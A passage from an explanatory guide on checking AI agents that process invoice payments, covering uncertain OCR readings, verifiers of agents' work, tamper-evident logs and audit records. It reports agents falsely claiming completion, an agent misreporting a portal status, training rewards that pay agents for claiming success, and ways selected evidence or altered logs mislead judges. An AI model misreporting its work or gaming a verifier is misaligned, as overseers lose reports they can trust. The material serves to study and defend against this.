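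Two different readers can still make the same mistake, because they read the same scan. If the copier has turned a 6 into a clear 8, both will read an 8. A faint digit can also mislead both, so the second reader should work from the full-size scan even if the first received a smaller image.

### Marking illegible, inferred and corrected text

When two readings differ, or a digit is hard to see, the record should show which characters are in doubt. Editors of inscriptions and papyri have used a shared set of signs for this, the Leiden Conventions, since the 1930s.

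| State of the text | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged, so the reading is uncertain | Dot under the character | 18,46̣0.00 |
| Lost, with no restoration | Dot in square brackets | 18,4[.]0.00 |
| Lost, and supplied by the editor | Character in square brackets | 18,4[6]0.00 |
| Wrong in the original, and corrected by the editor | Characters in angle brackets | 18,⟨46⟩0.00 |

An agent shouldn't put these signs directly into an amount. Dots already have a meaning there, and payment software may remove brackets. The earlier example "€18,4[6]0.00, bracketed digit faint" also uses square brackets differently, since an editor would take them to mean that the 6 was missing. Digital editions avoid this problem by using separate tags for unclear, missing, supplied and corrected text, and an agent can use separate fields in the same way. If a stain covers the 6, the output could look like this:

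| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| As printed | 18,4?0.00 |
| Character 5 | Illegible |
| Proposed reading | 6 |
| Basis | Net amount plus tax |
| Amount for payment | None until a clerk confirms it |

The same fields prevent the agent from changing a figure unnoticed. If the supplier misprinted the total as €18,640.00, that figure stays under "as printed", and the agent can propose €18,460.00 and give the sum as its reason.

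The agent also needs a way to detect when it may be wrong, and models' stated confidence is a poor guide to that. Jin and colleagues asked two models for a confidence score with each extracted value. The probability that a correct value scored higher than a wrong one ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. In one case, a model confused the sender of a document with the recipient and reported 95% confidence. Agreement among five answers from the same model was no better a guide, at 0.54 to 0.73.

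Combining outside signals worked much better. Jin and colleagues trained a small program on 34 features, including image sharpness, agreement with the OCR text, the usual position of a field, arithmetic and agreement with a second model. It scored 0.92 to 0.997 on the same measure. On real invoices, it allowed 28.1% of the fields to be approved automatically while keeping errors among them to 5%, compared with at most 0.3% using the models' own confidence. A 5% error rate is still far too high for payments. The scores also apply to whole fields, so they don't show which digit is in doubt.

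Comparing two readings character by character shows where they differ. If the agent reads 18,640.00 and the OCR software reads 18,460.00, a program can mark characters 4 and 5 of the agent's reading, counting the comma as a character.

> Rule 8, version 1, applies to every amount, date, name and account number that an agent reads from a scan. The agent records the text as printed and marks each character that is uncertain, illegible, supplied or corrected. A second reader of a different type also reads the scan, and a program adds an "uncertain" mark wherever the two readings differ. The payment software rejects any value that carries a mark. A clerk then looks at the scan, without seeing either reading, and types the value or records that it is illegible.

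## Checking an agent's report of what it did on screen

Rule 8 keeps doubtful amounts out of the payment software, so suppose the agent has the right amount. It enters €18,460.00 in the bank portal, clicks "Confirm" and reports "Invoice paid". The evidence for that report has to come from after the click, when the portal shows "scheduled".

### How often agents report work they did not finish

A false completion report is an agent's statement that it finished a task when it didn't. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, measured how often failed attempts ended this way. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. In most of these cases, the agent had not looked at the scene again before claiming success. Yet the agents often already had evidence of the failure, since a check that used only the last images they had received detected 70.2%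 of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Robot tasks differ a good deal from office software tasks, so these percentages may not apply to both.

Agents that write software make similar mistakes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". Every step in its log had happened, but the task was unfinished because the agent had uploaded the work to the main project. The request it was supposed to update tracked a contributor's separate copy.

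Admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. These numbers are small, but they suggest a company should spend most of its checking effort on reports of success.

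### Why the last screenshot may not settle the matter

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) explains that better image reading can't always reveal what a program has stored, because the program can draw the same screen from different files, databases and settings. A screenshot may therefore not meet Zhu and Chang's condition for sufficient evidence. For example, a spreadsheet cell that shows a total may contain a formula or a typed number, so a screenshot doesn't settle whether an agent told to insert a formula succeeded. A bank portal can have the same problem, because a web page can add a payment to its list before the bank's server has accepted it.

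A successful click is even weaker evidence. Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coati* that when Android reports a tap as successful, it means only that the system accepted the tap. Their phone agent therefore compares the screen before and after each action. When the model claims that a task is complete, the software examines the last result screen from every app the task used and reports the task as unverified if that evidence is insufficient. This reduced false completion claims by about a third. Before pressing a button such as "Submit" or "Pay", Coati also asks a model whether the screen shows every value the task requires. This is sensible for payments, which are hard to reverse.

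Other developers' tests also distinguish between an attempt and its effect. *ComponentBench* (2026) counts a task as done only once the change has taken effect, so choosing the right menu option isn't enough if the task also requires "Apply" or "Save". *CANDID* (2026) instructs its verifier to demand evidence that a save, export or message went through, and to risk rejecting a correct result rather than accept a false one.

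Yang and colleagues check the stored result directly. When their agent says it has finished, a separate checker receives only the original task and access to the machine, which it may inspect but not edit. It does not receive the agent's messages or reasons for stopping. In one case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloaded file contained all 14, but the checker found only eight in the calendar's storage and sent the agent back to work.

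However, the same checker passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined, mostly because it could not work out the correct values for itself. It could detect a missing or unsaved file, but it often missed a wrong number inside a saved one. Likewise, a bank record of an executed payment of €18,640.00 would prove that the agent had made a payment, but someone would still have to compare the amount with the one that passed Rule 4.

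### The Universal Verifier step by step

Companies often have only a recording of the agent's screens and actions. The Universal Verifier, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, judges such recordings of web tasks. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a procedure with these main steps:

1. A language model writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, without seeing what the agent did.
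2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
3. The program selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and a model extracts the evidence from them.
4. A model scores the criteria from the agent's actions and words alone, and later scores them again with the evidence from the screenshots.
5. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
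6. The verifier gives a score for how well the agent worked and a yes-or-no verdict on whether it achieved the user's goal.

In early versions, one model call both wrote the criteria and scored them, and it tended to write criteria that matched whatever the agent had done. Writing the criteria first prevents this, but the model can still invent requirements. One task asked for a concert and some songs by the performers, and an early list of criteria also included ticket prices and web links. For the invoice, an invented criterion such as "download a receipt" would cause a correct payment to be marked as a failure.

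The ratings in step 2 form a grid. This one uses invented scores from 0 to 10 for three screens in the bank portal:

| Screenshot | Enter €18,460.00 | Use the account on file | Submit one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41: completed form | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 42: "Confirm" dialog | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 43: payment list, "scheduled" | 7 | 0 | 10 |

A judge that sees only screenshot 43 has no evidence about the account number, but one given all the screenshots at once may overlook the relevant one, especially in a long task. The grid lets the verifier consider every screenshot but examine only a few for each criterion. In one typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the whole procedure took 65 model calls, many in parallel.

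The two rounds of scoring in step 4 help expose facts the agent invented or misread. When the agent's text and the screenshots conflict, the verifier follows the screenshots. In one task, the agent had to find a face wash that a men's magazine recommended and buy it on Amazon. It wrote the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". Nothing in its text gave reason to doubt the spelling, but the screenshots showed the correct name, and the verifier deducted a point. In another run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, although the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%.

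The two results in step 6 can differ. An agent that works correctly until a login page blocks it can get full marks for its work, but it fails on the outcome. A company that wants to know whether its supplier has been paid needs the outcome verdict.

### How often the Universal Verifier is wrong

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two older ones. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its actions, while WebJudge receives the actions and selected screenshots but not the final answer. The comparison used two datasets, in which people had labelled 140 and 106 runs. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that a verifier accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejected.

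| Verifier | Model | False positives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

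Much of the difference from the original versions comes from the newer model. With GPT-5.2, the older judges accepted far fewer failed runs, though still more than the Universal Verifier did. In keeping its false positive rate low, the Universal Verifier also rejected about a third of the successful runs. That is probably a good tradeoff for payments, because a clerk can review a rejected run, while an accepted one may never be checked.

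The comparison on the 106 runs favours the Universal Verifier, because the annotators saw its verdicts before they settled on their final labels. They changed 34 judgements, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. Measured against their earlier labels, the verifier's false positive rate was 5%, but it rejected 62% of the runs they had considered successful. Some annotators had missed errors, and one admitted to filling gaps with "likely true" background knowledge, but the final labels are still not fully independent of the verifier they were supposed to test.

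All 246 runs came from one small agent, Fara-7B, so the rates for a stronger agent may differ. The choice of judge can also greatly change how capable an agent appears. Fara-7B's success rate on the WebVoyager tasks was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier.

A payments department would also need a stricter standard for success. The verifier checks whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6. An accountant would not accept that in a payment. The department can require the exact amount, but the verifier would still check only the recorded screens, so it could not confirm that the bank had carried out the instruction.

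### VeriCUA and the agent's own word

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier from Google and the University of Hong Kong that can inspect the machine after the agent has stopped. The verifier explores the available apps, folders and databases before it writes its criteria. This exploration only helps it understand the app and find the evidence. Every mandatory criterion must still follow from the user's instruction, so the verifier doesn't repeat the mistake that the Universal Verifier avoids. If the task is to save a note, for example, the instruction requires the note to exist with the right text, and the exploration shows which folder the app uses.

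The verifier then chooses its own checks, such as taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database, and uses each result to decide what to examine next. It divides the evidence into two types. Attested evidence is an observation of the actual state, such as a screenshot taken after the action or the contents of a saved file. Asserted evidence shows only what the agent said or intended, such as its message that the task is complete, its log of attempted actions, or a screenshot from before the action. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can never satisfy a criterion by itself.

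The verifier is also a language model, so it might report a check it never made. Each of its findings must cite a check, and the surrounding software rejects any citation that doesn't match a check that was actually run. For example, if the verifier writes "the database contains one payment" without having queried the database, the finding doesn't count. The verifier can still misinterpret the result of a real check.

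Fixed rules then turn the findings into a verdict. When VeriCUA has access to the machine, it can confirm a criterion from one attested observation of stored data, but it needs two separate checks to reject a criterion. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier abstains, which corresponds to Zhao's "undecidable".

In one test, a user asked an agent to record a single video on a phone. The agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two verifiers accepted the run, but a third, VeriCUA, read the phone's media storage, found the extra clips and rejected the report. A company needs the same kind of check for payments, because an agent that submits a transfer twice can truthfully show a confirmation for either one. Across three test environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports, more than either verifier it was compared with.

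Access to stored data was important for these results. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen and 82% when it had file and database access. It accepted three failed runs in both cases.

Inspection can also change the evidence. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who use the name *VeriCUA* for a different verifier, warn that clicking through an app alters the state the checker is supposed to judge. Sun and colleagues allow only approved read operations and compare hashes of the stored data before and after each check. For a bank portal, the verifier should have its own login that can view payments but not create, change or cancel them.

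Wang and colleagues also found that larger models were not much better at choosing the checks. Without special training, models ranging in size from 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 agreed with the correct verdicts 68% to 70% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. Training the small model on what to check and when to stop raised its agreement to 74%, which is still far too low for approving payments without other evidence.

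### What the error rates mean for 1,000 runs

A company that receives an accepted report wants to know how likely it is to be false. As with alarms from a forgery detector, this depends on how common failures are as well as on the error rates. If F is the share of runs that fail, P is the false positive rate and R is the share of successful runs that the verifier accepts, then

false share of accepted runs = F × P / (F × P + (1 − F) × R).

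On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues report P = 7.7% and R = 87.9% for VeriCUA, and P = 15.4% and R = 69.7% for a single-pass judge that sees only the task and the last screenshot. They also tested a model-written script that inspects the machine. The table applies these rates to 1,000 runs, of which 300 fail.

| Verifier | Successful runs accepted, of 700 | Failed runs accepted, of 300 | False share of accepted runs |
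|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA | 615 | 23 | 3.6% |
| Script written by a model | 594 | 51 | 7.9% |
| Single-pass judge | 488 | 46 | 8.7% |

VeriCUA accepts half as many failed runs as the single-pass judge and accepts more of the successful ones. The 85 successful runs it doesn't accept include the ones on which it abstained, which a clerk could settle by looking at the evidence. If half of all runs failed, the share of VeriCUA's accepted runs that had failed would rise to 8.1% with the same verifier, so a company has to estimate its own agent's failure rate before using such a figure.

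Only 41 of the AndroidWorld runs had failed, and VeriCUA accepted three of them, or 7.3% (the published rate is 7.7%). With so few failures, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 20%. At 20%, about 9% of the accepted runs in the example would be failures, no better than the estimate for the single-pass judge.

The reference verdicts contain errors too. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, VeriCUA appeared to accept 28 failed runs, but Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of these to mistakes in the benchmark's own evaluator. Checking a run on the phone tasks took about a minute and a half and 39,200 tokens, which is reasonable for an €18,460.00 payment but a lot for a routine click.

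### SmartSnap and evidence that the agent selects

The agent could also collect evidence while it can still see the screen. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained phone agents to do this. After finishing a task, the agent selects one to three exhibits, each an action and the screen that followed it. It submits only the exhibits' numbers, and ordinary software copies the recorded contents. A judge then receives the task, the agent's final message and the exhibits. The agent can't alter the exhibits, but it does choose which steps the judge sees.

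Pairing an action with its result is better than submitting a final screenshot, which may show only the home page the agent returned to afterwards. The agent may also take extra steps just to produce evidence. For example, after installing a browser extension, it can look for the extension's icon, because a closed installation window doesn't show that the extension loaded. Similarly, a payment agent could open the list of payments after clicking "Confirm".

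Training on this method raised the success rate of one 8-billion-parameter model from 10.1% to 36.2% on a set of phone tasks, as measured by a separate judge with access to the complete runs. The paper does not report how often a judge wrongly accepted the evidence agents selected themselves, so the improvement doesn't show that such evidence is reliable. The agents and the training judge worked from text descriptions of the screen, not from images.

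The rewards used in training give an agent a reason to claim success. An agent earns 0.2 points for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the judge accepts the task as complete. If it has failed and admits it, it can get at most 0.2. If it has failed but claims success, its expected reward is

0.2 + 0.8q,

where q is the probability that the judge makes a mistake. Claiming success therefore pays more whenever the judge is fallible. The judge's instructions also require it to fail any report that admits failure, and the agent's instructions say "Never give up or state that a task is impossible." This may encourage persistence in training, where every task has a solution. At work, it would discourage the admissions of failure that turned out to be so reliable in *AgentSWE*. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of such training methods, describes keeping a judge robust while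 agents train against it as an open problem.

Self-selected exhibits can mislead even if every one of them is genuine:

| What happened in the portal | Exhibit that the agent selects | What the judge does not see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted the payment twice | The second click and its confirmation | The first confirmation |
| The agent submitted the payment, then cancelled it | The click and its confirmation | The cancellation |
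| The agent opened last month's payment to the same supplier | The click on that payment and the word "executed" | The date, which is further down the page |

In the first two cases, a run with exactly one payment could produce the same exhibits, so the evidence fails Zhu and Chang's condition. SmartSnap tells its judge to assume that anything missing from the exhibits did not happen. This rule works against an agent that skipped a required step, since the agent can't show that step. But it helps an agent that took an unwanted step, because the judge must assume that the other payment or the cancellation never happened.

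A company can measure this risk before it relies on such evidence. It collects 59 runs that it knows ended in a duplicate, cancelled or wrong payment. For each run, a tester selects the three exhibits that make it look most successful, and the judge gives a verdict. The judge later assesses the same runs from the complete recordings. If the judge accepts many more runs with the selected exhibits than with the recordings, selection is the problem. If the judge accepts none of the 59, the company can rule out an acceptance rate of 5% or more, as in Rule 6. A tester selects the exhibits because the agent's usual choices might not show how bad the result could be.

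The exhibits still help the verifier find the relevant screen quickly, as long as it can also look elsewhere. When checking payments, the verifier should always count the entries in the complete list.

### "Scheduled" and "paid"

Most of these verifiers judge whether the agent completed its task, but an agent can complete a task and still misreport what it did. For example, a reasonable user who asked an agent to pay an invoice might well accept a payment scheduled for two days later. The Universal Verifier could then mark the task as successful, even though the agent's report of "paid" is wrong. The company therefore has to check the report's statements as well as the task's result.

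*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho et al., 2026) measured this difference on real websites. It checked whether each answer seemed to complete the task, whether the agent had seen the necessary evidence, and whether its main claims stayed within that evidence. On 70 English tasks, a Gemini agent seemed successful in 87.1% but met all three conditions in only 55.7%. In one example, an agent asked to find out what the health website WebMD says about burnout reported that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition. The agent had only reached a page of loosely related search results, and the statement appeared nowhere on the screen.

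In the same study, the automated judge's agreement with people was 89% to 97% when it first wrote down the evidence in each screenshot and then compared the claims with those notes. When it worked directly from the images, agreement was only 58% to 72%. For the payment, the judge should therefore write down the portal's exact status before it reads the agent's report.

Applying Sun and colleagues' two types of evidence to the invoice gives this result:

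| Evidence | Type | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message "Invoice paid" | Asserted | Nothing about the payment |
| Screenshot of the form before the click | Asserted | The agent was about to submit €18,460.00 |
| Log entry for the click on "Confirm" | Asserted | The agent tried to submit the payment |
| Portal page after the click: "scheduled" for 4 December | Attested, but can change | The portal listed a payment for that date |
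| Bank statement with one debit of €18,460.00 on 4 December | Attested and lasting | The bank took the money from the account |

The last item does not exist yet when the agent stops on 2 December, so no verifier can confirm "paid" that day, however well it reads the screen. SmartSnap gives its judge a suitable rule for this case, that a completed transfer must show the status "Completed" and not just "Processing". The agent should report "The portal lists a payment of €18,460.00 as scheduled for 4 December", and a separate program should check the outcome later.

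> Rule 9, version 1, applies to every payment an agent submits. At the end of the task, the agent reports the status in the portal's own words. It must not write "paid" if the portal shows "scheduled", "pending" or "processing". On the first working day after the payment date, a program that the agent cannot change reads the bank statements through a read-only login. The claim that the company paid the invoice passes if the statements since the start of the task show exactly one debit for that invoice, for the amount that passed Rule 4 and to the account number in the supplier's file. It fails if they show no debit, more than one, or a different amount or account. It stays undecided if any statement is missing.

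The program compares the account number because a bank will also carry out a payment to a fraudster. If the invoice listed a new account, the change must have been settled under Rule 5 before the agent submitted anything. A debit doesn't prove that the supplier received the money, since the supplier's bank may return it. The return would appear as a credit on a later statement, so the program should keep checking for several days and reopen the claim if it finds one.

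## Keeping records that an outsider can audit

Rule 9 settles within days whether the company paid the invoice, but a tax inspector, a new auditor or the supplier's lawyer may ask about the payment years later. Suppose one of them asks in 2029 how the agent arrived at €18,460.00. By then the provider has retired the model, the company has replaced its archive software, and the clerk who read the total works elsewhere. The outsider has to rely on the records alone and has no particular reason to trust the company that kept them.

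### What archivists keep with a record

The InterPARES project studied how to keep digital records trustworthy over decades. MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust II* lists the facts that should stay attached to each record. Some establish its identity, including the persons involved, the matter it concerns, its dates, its attachments and its link to related records. Archivists also use several of these to detect forgeries. Others help demonstrate the record's integrity: which office handled it, which office keeps the official copy, what kinds of notes people added, and what technical changes the file has undergone.

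The organisations in the project's case studies worried more about integrity than identity, and many never recorded how their records were related. A folder of 200 hashed screenshots has the same weakness if nothing shows which invoice each one belongs to.

Archivists could rely on an unbroken line of custody for paper records, but digital records need more, because saving one takes it apart into digital components and opening it builds a copy from them, as Duranti and Rogers (2019) explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the InterPARES project's later findings. An archive can therefore preserve only the ability to reproduce the record. InterPARES extended the idea of custody to a "chain of preservation", which also covers storing, retrieving and displaying records. For each reproduction, the archive documents the date, the person responsible, how the copy relates to the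 file it received, and any effect on form or content.

If the company saved the bank portal's page code without its style files, a browser in 2029 may arrange the columns differently and put "scheduled" next to the wrong payment. The company should keep the style files and the browser version, and compare the reproduced page with the original screenshot.

Digitally signed records still need this work. Duranti points out that authentication shows what a record is at one moment but does not establish its authenticity over time. Converting a file to a newer format also breaks its signature, so the archive has to keep the signed original and document the conversion.

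MacNeil also requires a trusted custodian to have no reason to alter the records. A company that might be sued over a payment has such a reason, so an outside archive should hold a copy.

### After the model is retired

A claim depends on software that may disappear before the file format does. Archivists use the term "paradata" for information about the procedures, tools and people behind a record. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) applies the term to AI tools in archives. For the invoice agent, paradata would include the model version, the prompt and settings, the code that processed the answer, and the test results under Rule 6.

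Nobody can query a retired model, and even an available model may answer the same question differently. Zhu and Chang therefore start from the model's recorded raw output and use software to repeat every later step. They do not claim that another call to the model would produce the same text. The same approach would show whether the invoice agent's model wrote the wrong amount or a later program changed it.

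| Question in 2029 | What the company must have kept | Can an auditor settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the scan of page 3 show €18,460.00? | The scan | Yes, without the model |
| Did later software change the model's amount? | The raw output and the software | Yes, by running the software again |
| How often did the model misread such invoices? | The Rule 6 results and test images | Only within the limits of that test |
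| Did the amount come from the cited rectangle? | The result of a masking test | Only if someone ran the test in time |

The last row gives the company a reason to run masking tests on a sample of claims before the provider switches a model off. If the agent uses an open-weight model, the company can store the weights and run the tests later, but it also has to keep software and hardware that can run the model.

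### How a hash chain protects a log

A hash protects a single file. A hash chain protects the contents and order of a whole log, because each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the i-th entry in a fixed text format and ‖ means that the program joins the two values. Suppose entry 1 records the invoice total, entry 2 the payment instruction and entry 3 the portal's status. If someone later changes the total in entry 1, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the two hashes that follow.

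Someone with full access to the log could recompute all three. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, notes that only a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere can reveal such a rewrite, and provides a way to export that hash. Signing each entry doesn't help against a company that holds the key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that a log run by the operator can provide evidence of tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

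A chain that has lost its newest entries still verifies, because the remaining links are intact. In Shaw's example, a control system permits an agent's $450 refund, then a database crash erases the record of that permission, and the shortened chain passes every check. Shaw produced such losses by letting a database confirm entries before it had written them to disk. Crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that the system had already sent out, and every chain verified.

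The usual version of Shaw's system writes each decision to disk before it answers, and refuses to answer if the write fails. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, every decision that reached a client was in the log. On one laptop, the system handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for a single customer, which is ample for an accounts department. But the log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's deadline, so an entry that permits a payment doesn't show that the payment happened.

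### The fourth email

A log entry that was never written is harder to detect than one that was deleted. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

To illustrate the problem, Zhao describes a firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log for March lists three emails with attachments, and its signatures and hash chain are valid. The mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four such emails from the agent's account.

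The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorisation server has no record of permission for this email either, but the email violates the policy for agents only if an agent sent it. Zhao therefore calls the case undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, identifies the sender.

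Zhao also proves that if the audited party can leave out an action without changing any independent record, no signature, hash chain or outside copy of its own entries can justify the verdict "supported". All of them remain valid after the omission. An auditor therefore needs a second record that neither the agent nor its team writes, and has to check each record against the other. An email that appears only in the email gateway's record points to a gap in the agent's log, while one that appears only in the agent's log may never have left the firm.

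Zhao's case is invented, but Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, measured the same problem in real agent software. In all 16 frameworks they audited, only the harness, the program that runs an agent, wrote the log. They then made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, by leaving out a model's reply or inventing a sentence, and the hash chain still verified every time.

They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. When the model requested several actions at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

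Careful reading did little to expose altered logs:

| Checker | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Program with a second record | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. The second record was a ledger kept outside the harness. It captured the traffic between the harness and the model, and the processes the agent started. Giving models the ledger along with the log did not help them identify the faults in the runs, so it is better to have a program compare the two records.

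If a company controls both the harness and the ledger, the ledger mainly protects against faulty software. An outside auditor needs records from parties with less reason to help the company, such as bank statements for payments. For readings, the model provider may hold a copy of each request and answer. In one part of the study, the provider's copies matched the ledger byte for byte.

### A list made before the work starts

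The bank can confirm every payment but has no record of an invoice that the agent read and never paid. Zhu and Chang address a similar gap in tests of AI agents, where an operator might publish only the favourable runs. Their ClaimReceipt system has the operator sign a manifest before the first run. The manifest lists every planned run, the software versions, the retry rules and the method for calculating results. Each run then receives a ticket and must end with a receipt, even if it fails.

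The public receipt contains the run's identifier, final status, and results, along with hashes that link it to the manifest and supporting files. A separate encrypted file holds private data, every attempt, and the model's raw and processed outputs. Together with the ticket, this takes up 9.9 kB per run.

The receipt must also commit the operator to the private data without revealing it. An ordinary hash can reveal a short value. For example, there are only ten million amounts up to €100,000.00, so anyone could hash them all within seconds and find the match. ClaimReceipt combines the value with a secret random number before hashing and keeps that number in the encrypted file.

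Zhu and Chang first applied the system to 1,392 records from earlier simulated sales between agents. It reproduced all five verdicts that people had reached by hand, including the rejection of a comparison whose two groups had used different offer formats. Five verdicts are too few to estimate its accuracy. The manifests for these runs were also reconstructed afterwards, so they could not show whether anyone had left out a run.

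For the second test, they signed and timestamped a list of 30 transactions before issuing the first ticket. All 30 produced receipts, 24 for accepted offers and six for rejected ones. They then removed the last receipt. The other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the system reported coverage as inconclusive because the list required 30. When they withheld the private data instead, coverage passed, but eight kinds of claim about money and rule-following became inconclusive. Creating the tickets and receipts added 0.021% to the time the model needed.

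A transaction that never gets onto the list remains invisible, and in this test one operator held all the keys. A company can adapt the method to invoices if different people control the list and the agent:

Rule 10, version 1, applies to every invoice an agent handles. Before the agent receives the invoice, the mailroom's software assigns it the next number in an unbroken series and records the page count and the scan's hash. Every number must end with a receipt marked "payment submitted", "declined" or "failed". Each evening, the software has an outside authority timestamp the list of numbers and the latest hash of the agent's log. Each month, someone outside the accounts department compares the list, the agent's log and the bank statements in both directions. Whether the records are complete remains undecided while a receipt is missing or a debit has no number.

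This rule would not cover an invoice that the mailroom loses before numbering it. The supplier's list of unpaid invoices would show it, so the monthly comparison should include those lists where suppliers send them.

### From a supported claim to an approved payment

Before an invoice is paid, somebody decides from the evidence that it is "approved". *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examines what a record of such a decision must contain. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is truthful and lets an outsider use only the record and the documents behind it to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it.

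Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. Record A answers most of them, such as what the claim was, what evidence supported it and what it does not establish. Four answers are missing or incomplete, and an approval could add them like this:

| Question | Entry for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Why was the matter not already settled? | The 6 was faint in the reduced image |
| What must stay true for the approval to hold? | The supplier's account must not change before payment |
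| Can someone repeat the decision? | The clerk's reading, yes; the model's reading, no |
| Where can someone challenge it? | With the head of accounts, who did not approve it |

Software can check whether such fields are present, but their presence proves little. Brandes planted one defect in each of 164 copies of invented records. A standard format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including those with empty answers. Three further checks, which Brandes had designed to catch the remaining defects, caught all of them.

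Brandes rewrote a disagreement between reviewers as a unanimous decision, and no check caught the false record. Only another record, such as the reviewers' original votes, could expose it. A second record truthfully described a decision that misapplied its own rule. It also passed every check, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule to the listed evidence, so a truthful record is useful even when the decision was bad.

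Records can lack important information even when their format is good. Brandes examined 25 explanations that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in a required field. A language model coded the explanations and Brandes checked the coding, so the count is only a rough guide.

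### Linking the scan to the payment

W3C's PROV standard offers a common way to connect all these records. It describes entities, such as files and claims, activities that use or produce them, and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. This graph for the invoice uses its notation, with shortened names:

```
wasGeneratedBy(scan, scanning)
wasAssociatedWith(scanning, scanner)
used(resizing, scan)
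wasGeneratedBy(image, resizing)
used(reading, image)
used(reading, purchase_order)
wasGeneratedBy(claim, reading)
wasDerivedFrom(claim, image)
wasAssociatedWith(reading, payment_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(payment_agent, company)
used(submission, claim)
wasGeneratedBy(instruction, submission)
used(execution, instruction)
wasGeneratedBy(debit, execution)
wasAssociatedWith(execution, bank)
```

An auditor who starts with the debit can follow these lines back through the payment instruction and the claim to the scan. PROV also allows a location on a "used" line, which can hold the rectangle on page 3. A program can also follow the graph forward from the scan, so if someone discovers in 2029 that the scanner swapped digits, as the Xerox machines did, the company can list every payment that depended on that scanner's output.

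The line "wasDerivedFrom(claim, image)" needs its own evidence, since the amount could also have come from the purchase order. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The picture does not derive from that paint, even though the painter used the paint and produced the picture. PROV leaves users to decide when a derivation exists, so the company should record whether a masking test supports the line or the agent only asserted it.

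The graph also has to show who wrote each part. PROV can group statements into a "bundle" and attribute the bundle to an author. The three lines about the execution and the debit belong in a bundle attributed to the bank only if they come from the bank's own data. If the payment agent wrote them, the graph would look just as complete, but an auditor would have only the agent's word for what those lines state.

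### What the company should not keep

A complete record of a task also contains a lot of information unrelated to the claim. A screenshot of the bank portal may show other suppliers' account numbers, or a message about a colleague's illness that popped up as the screenshot was taken. The agent's keystroke log can contain a password in full, even though the screen usually shows it as dots.

A separate program should enter the password, and the log should record only "password entered", because no claim about an invoice depends on a password. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, which is easy for a mail gateway that logs a recipient, a time and a hash. Screenshots are harder to limit in advance, but the company can protect them in several ways, which affect later checks differently.

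| Measure | What a reviewer can still check | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
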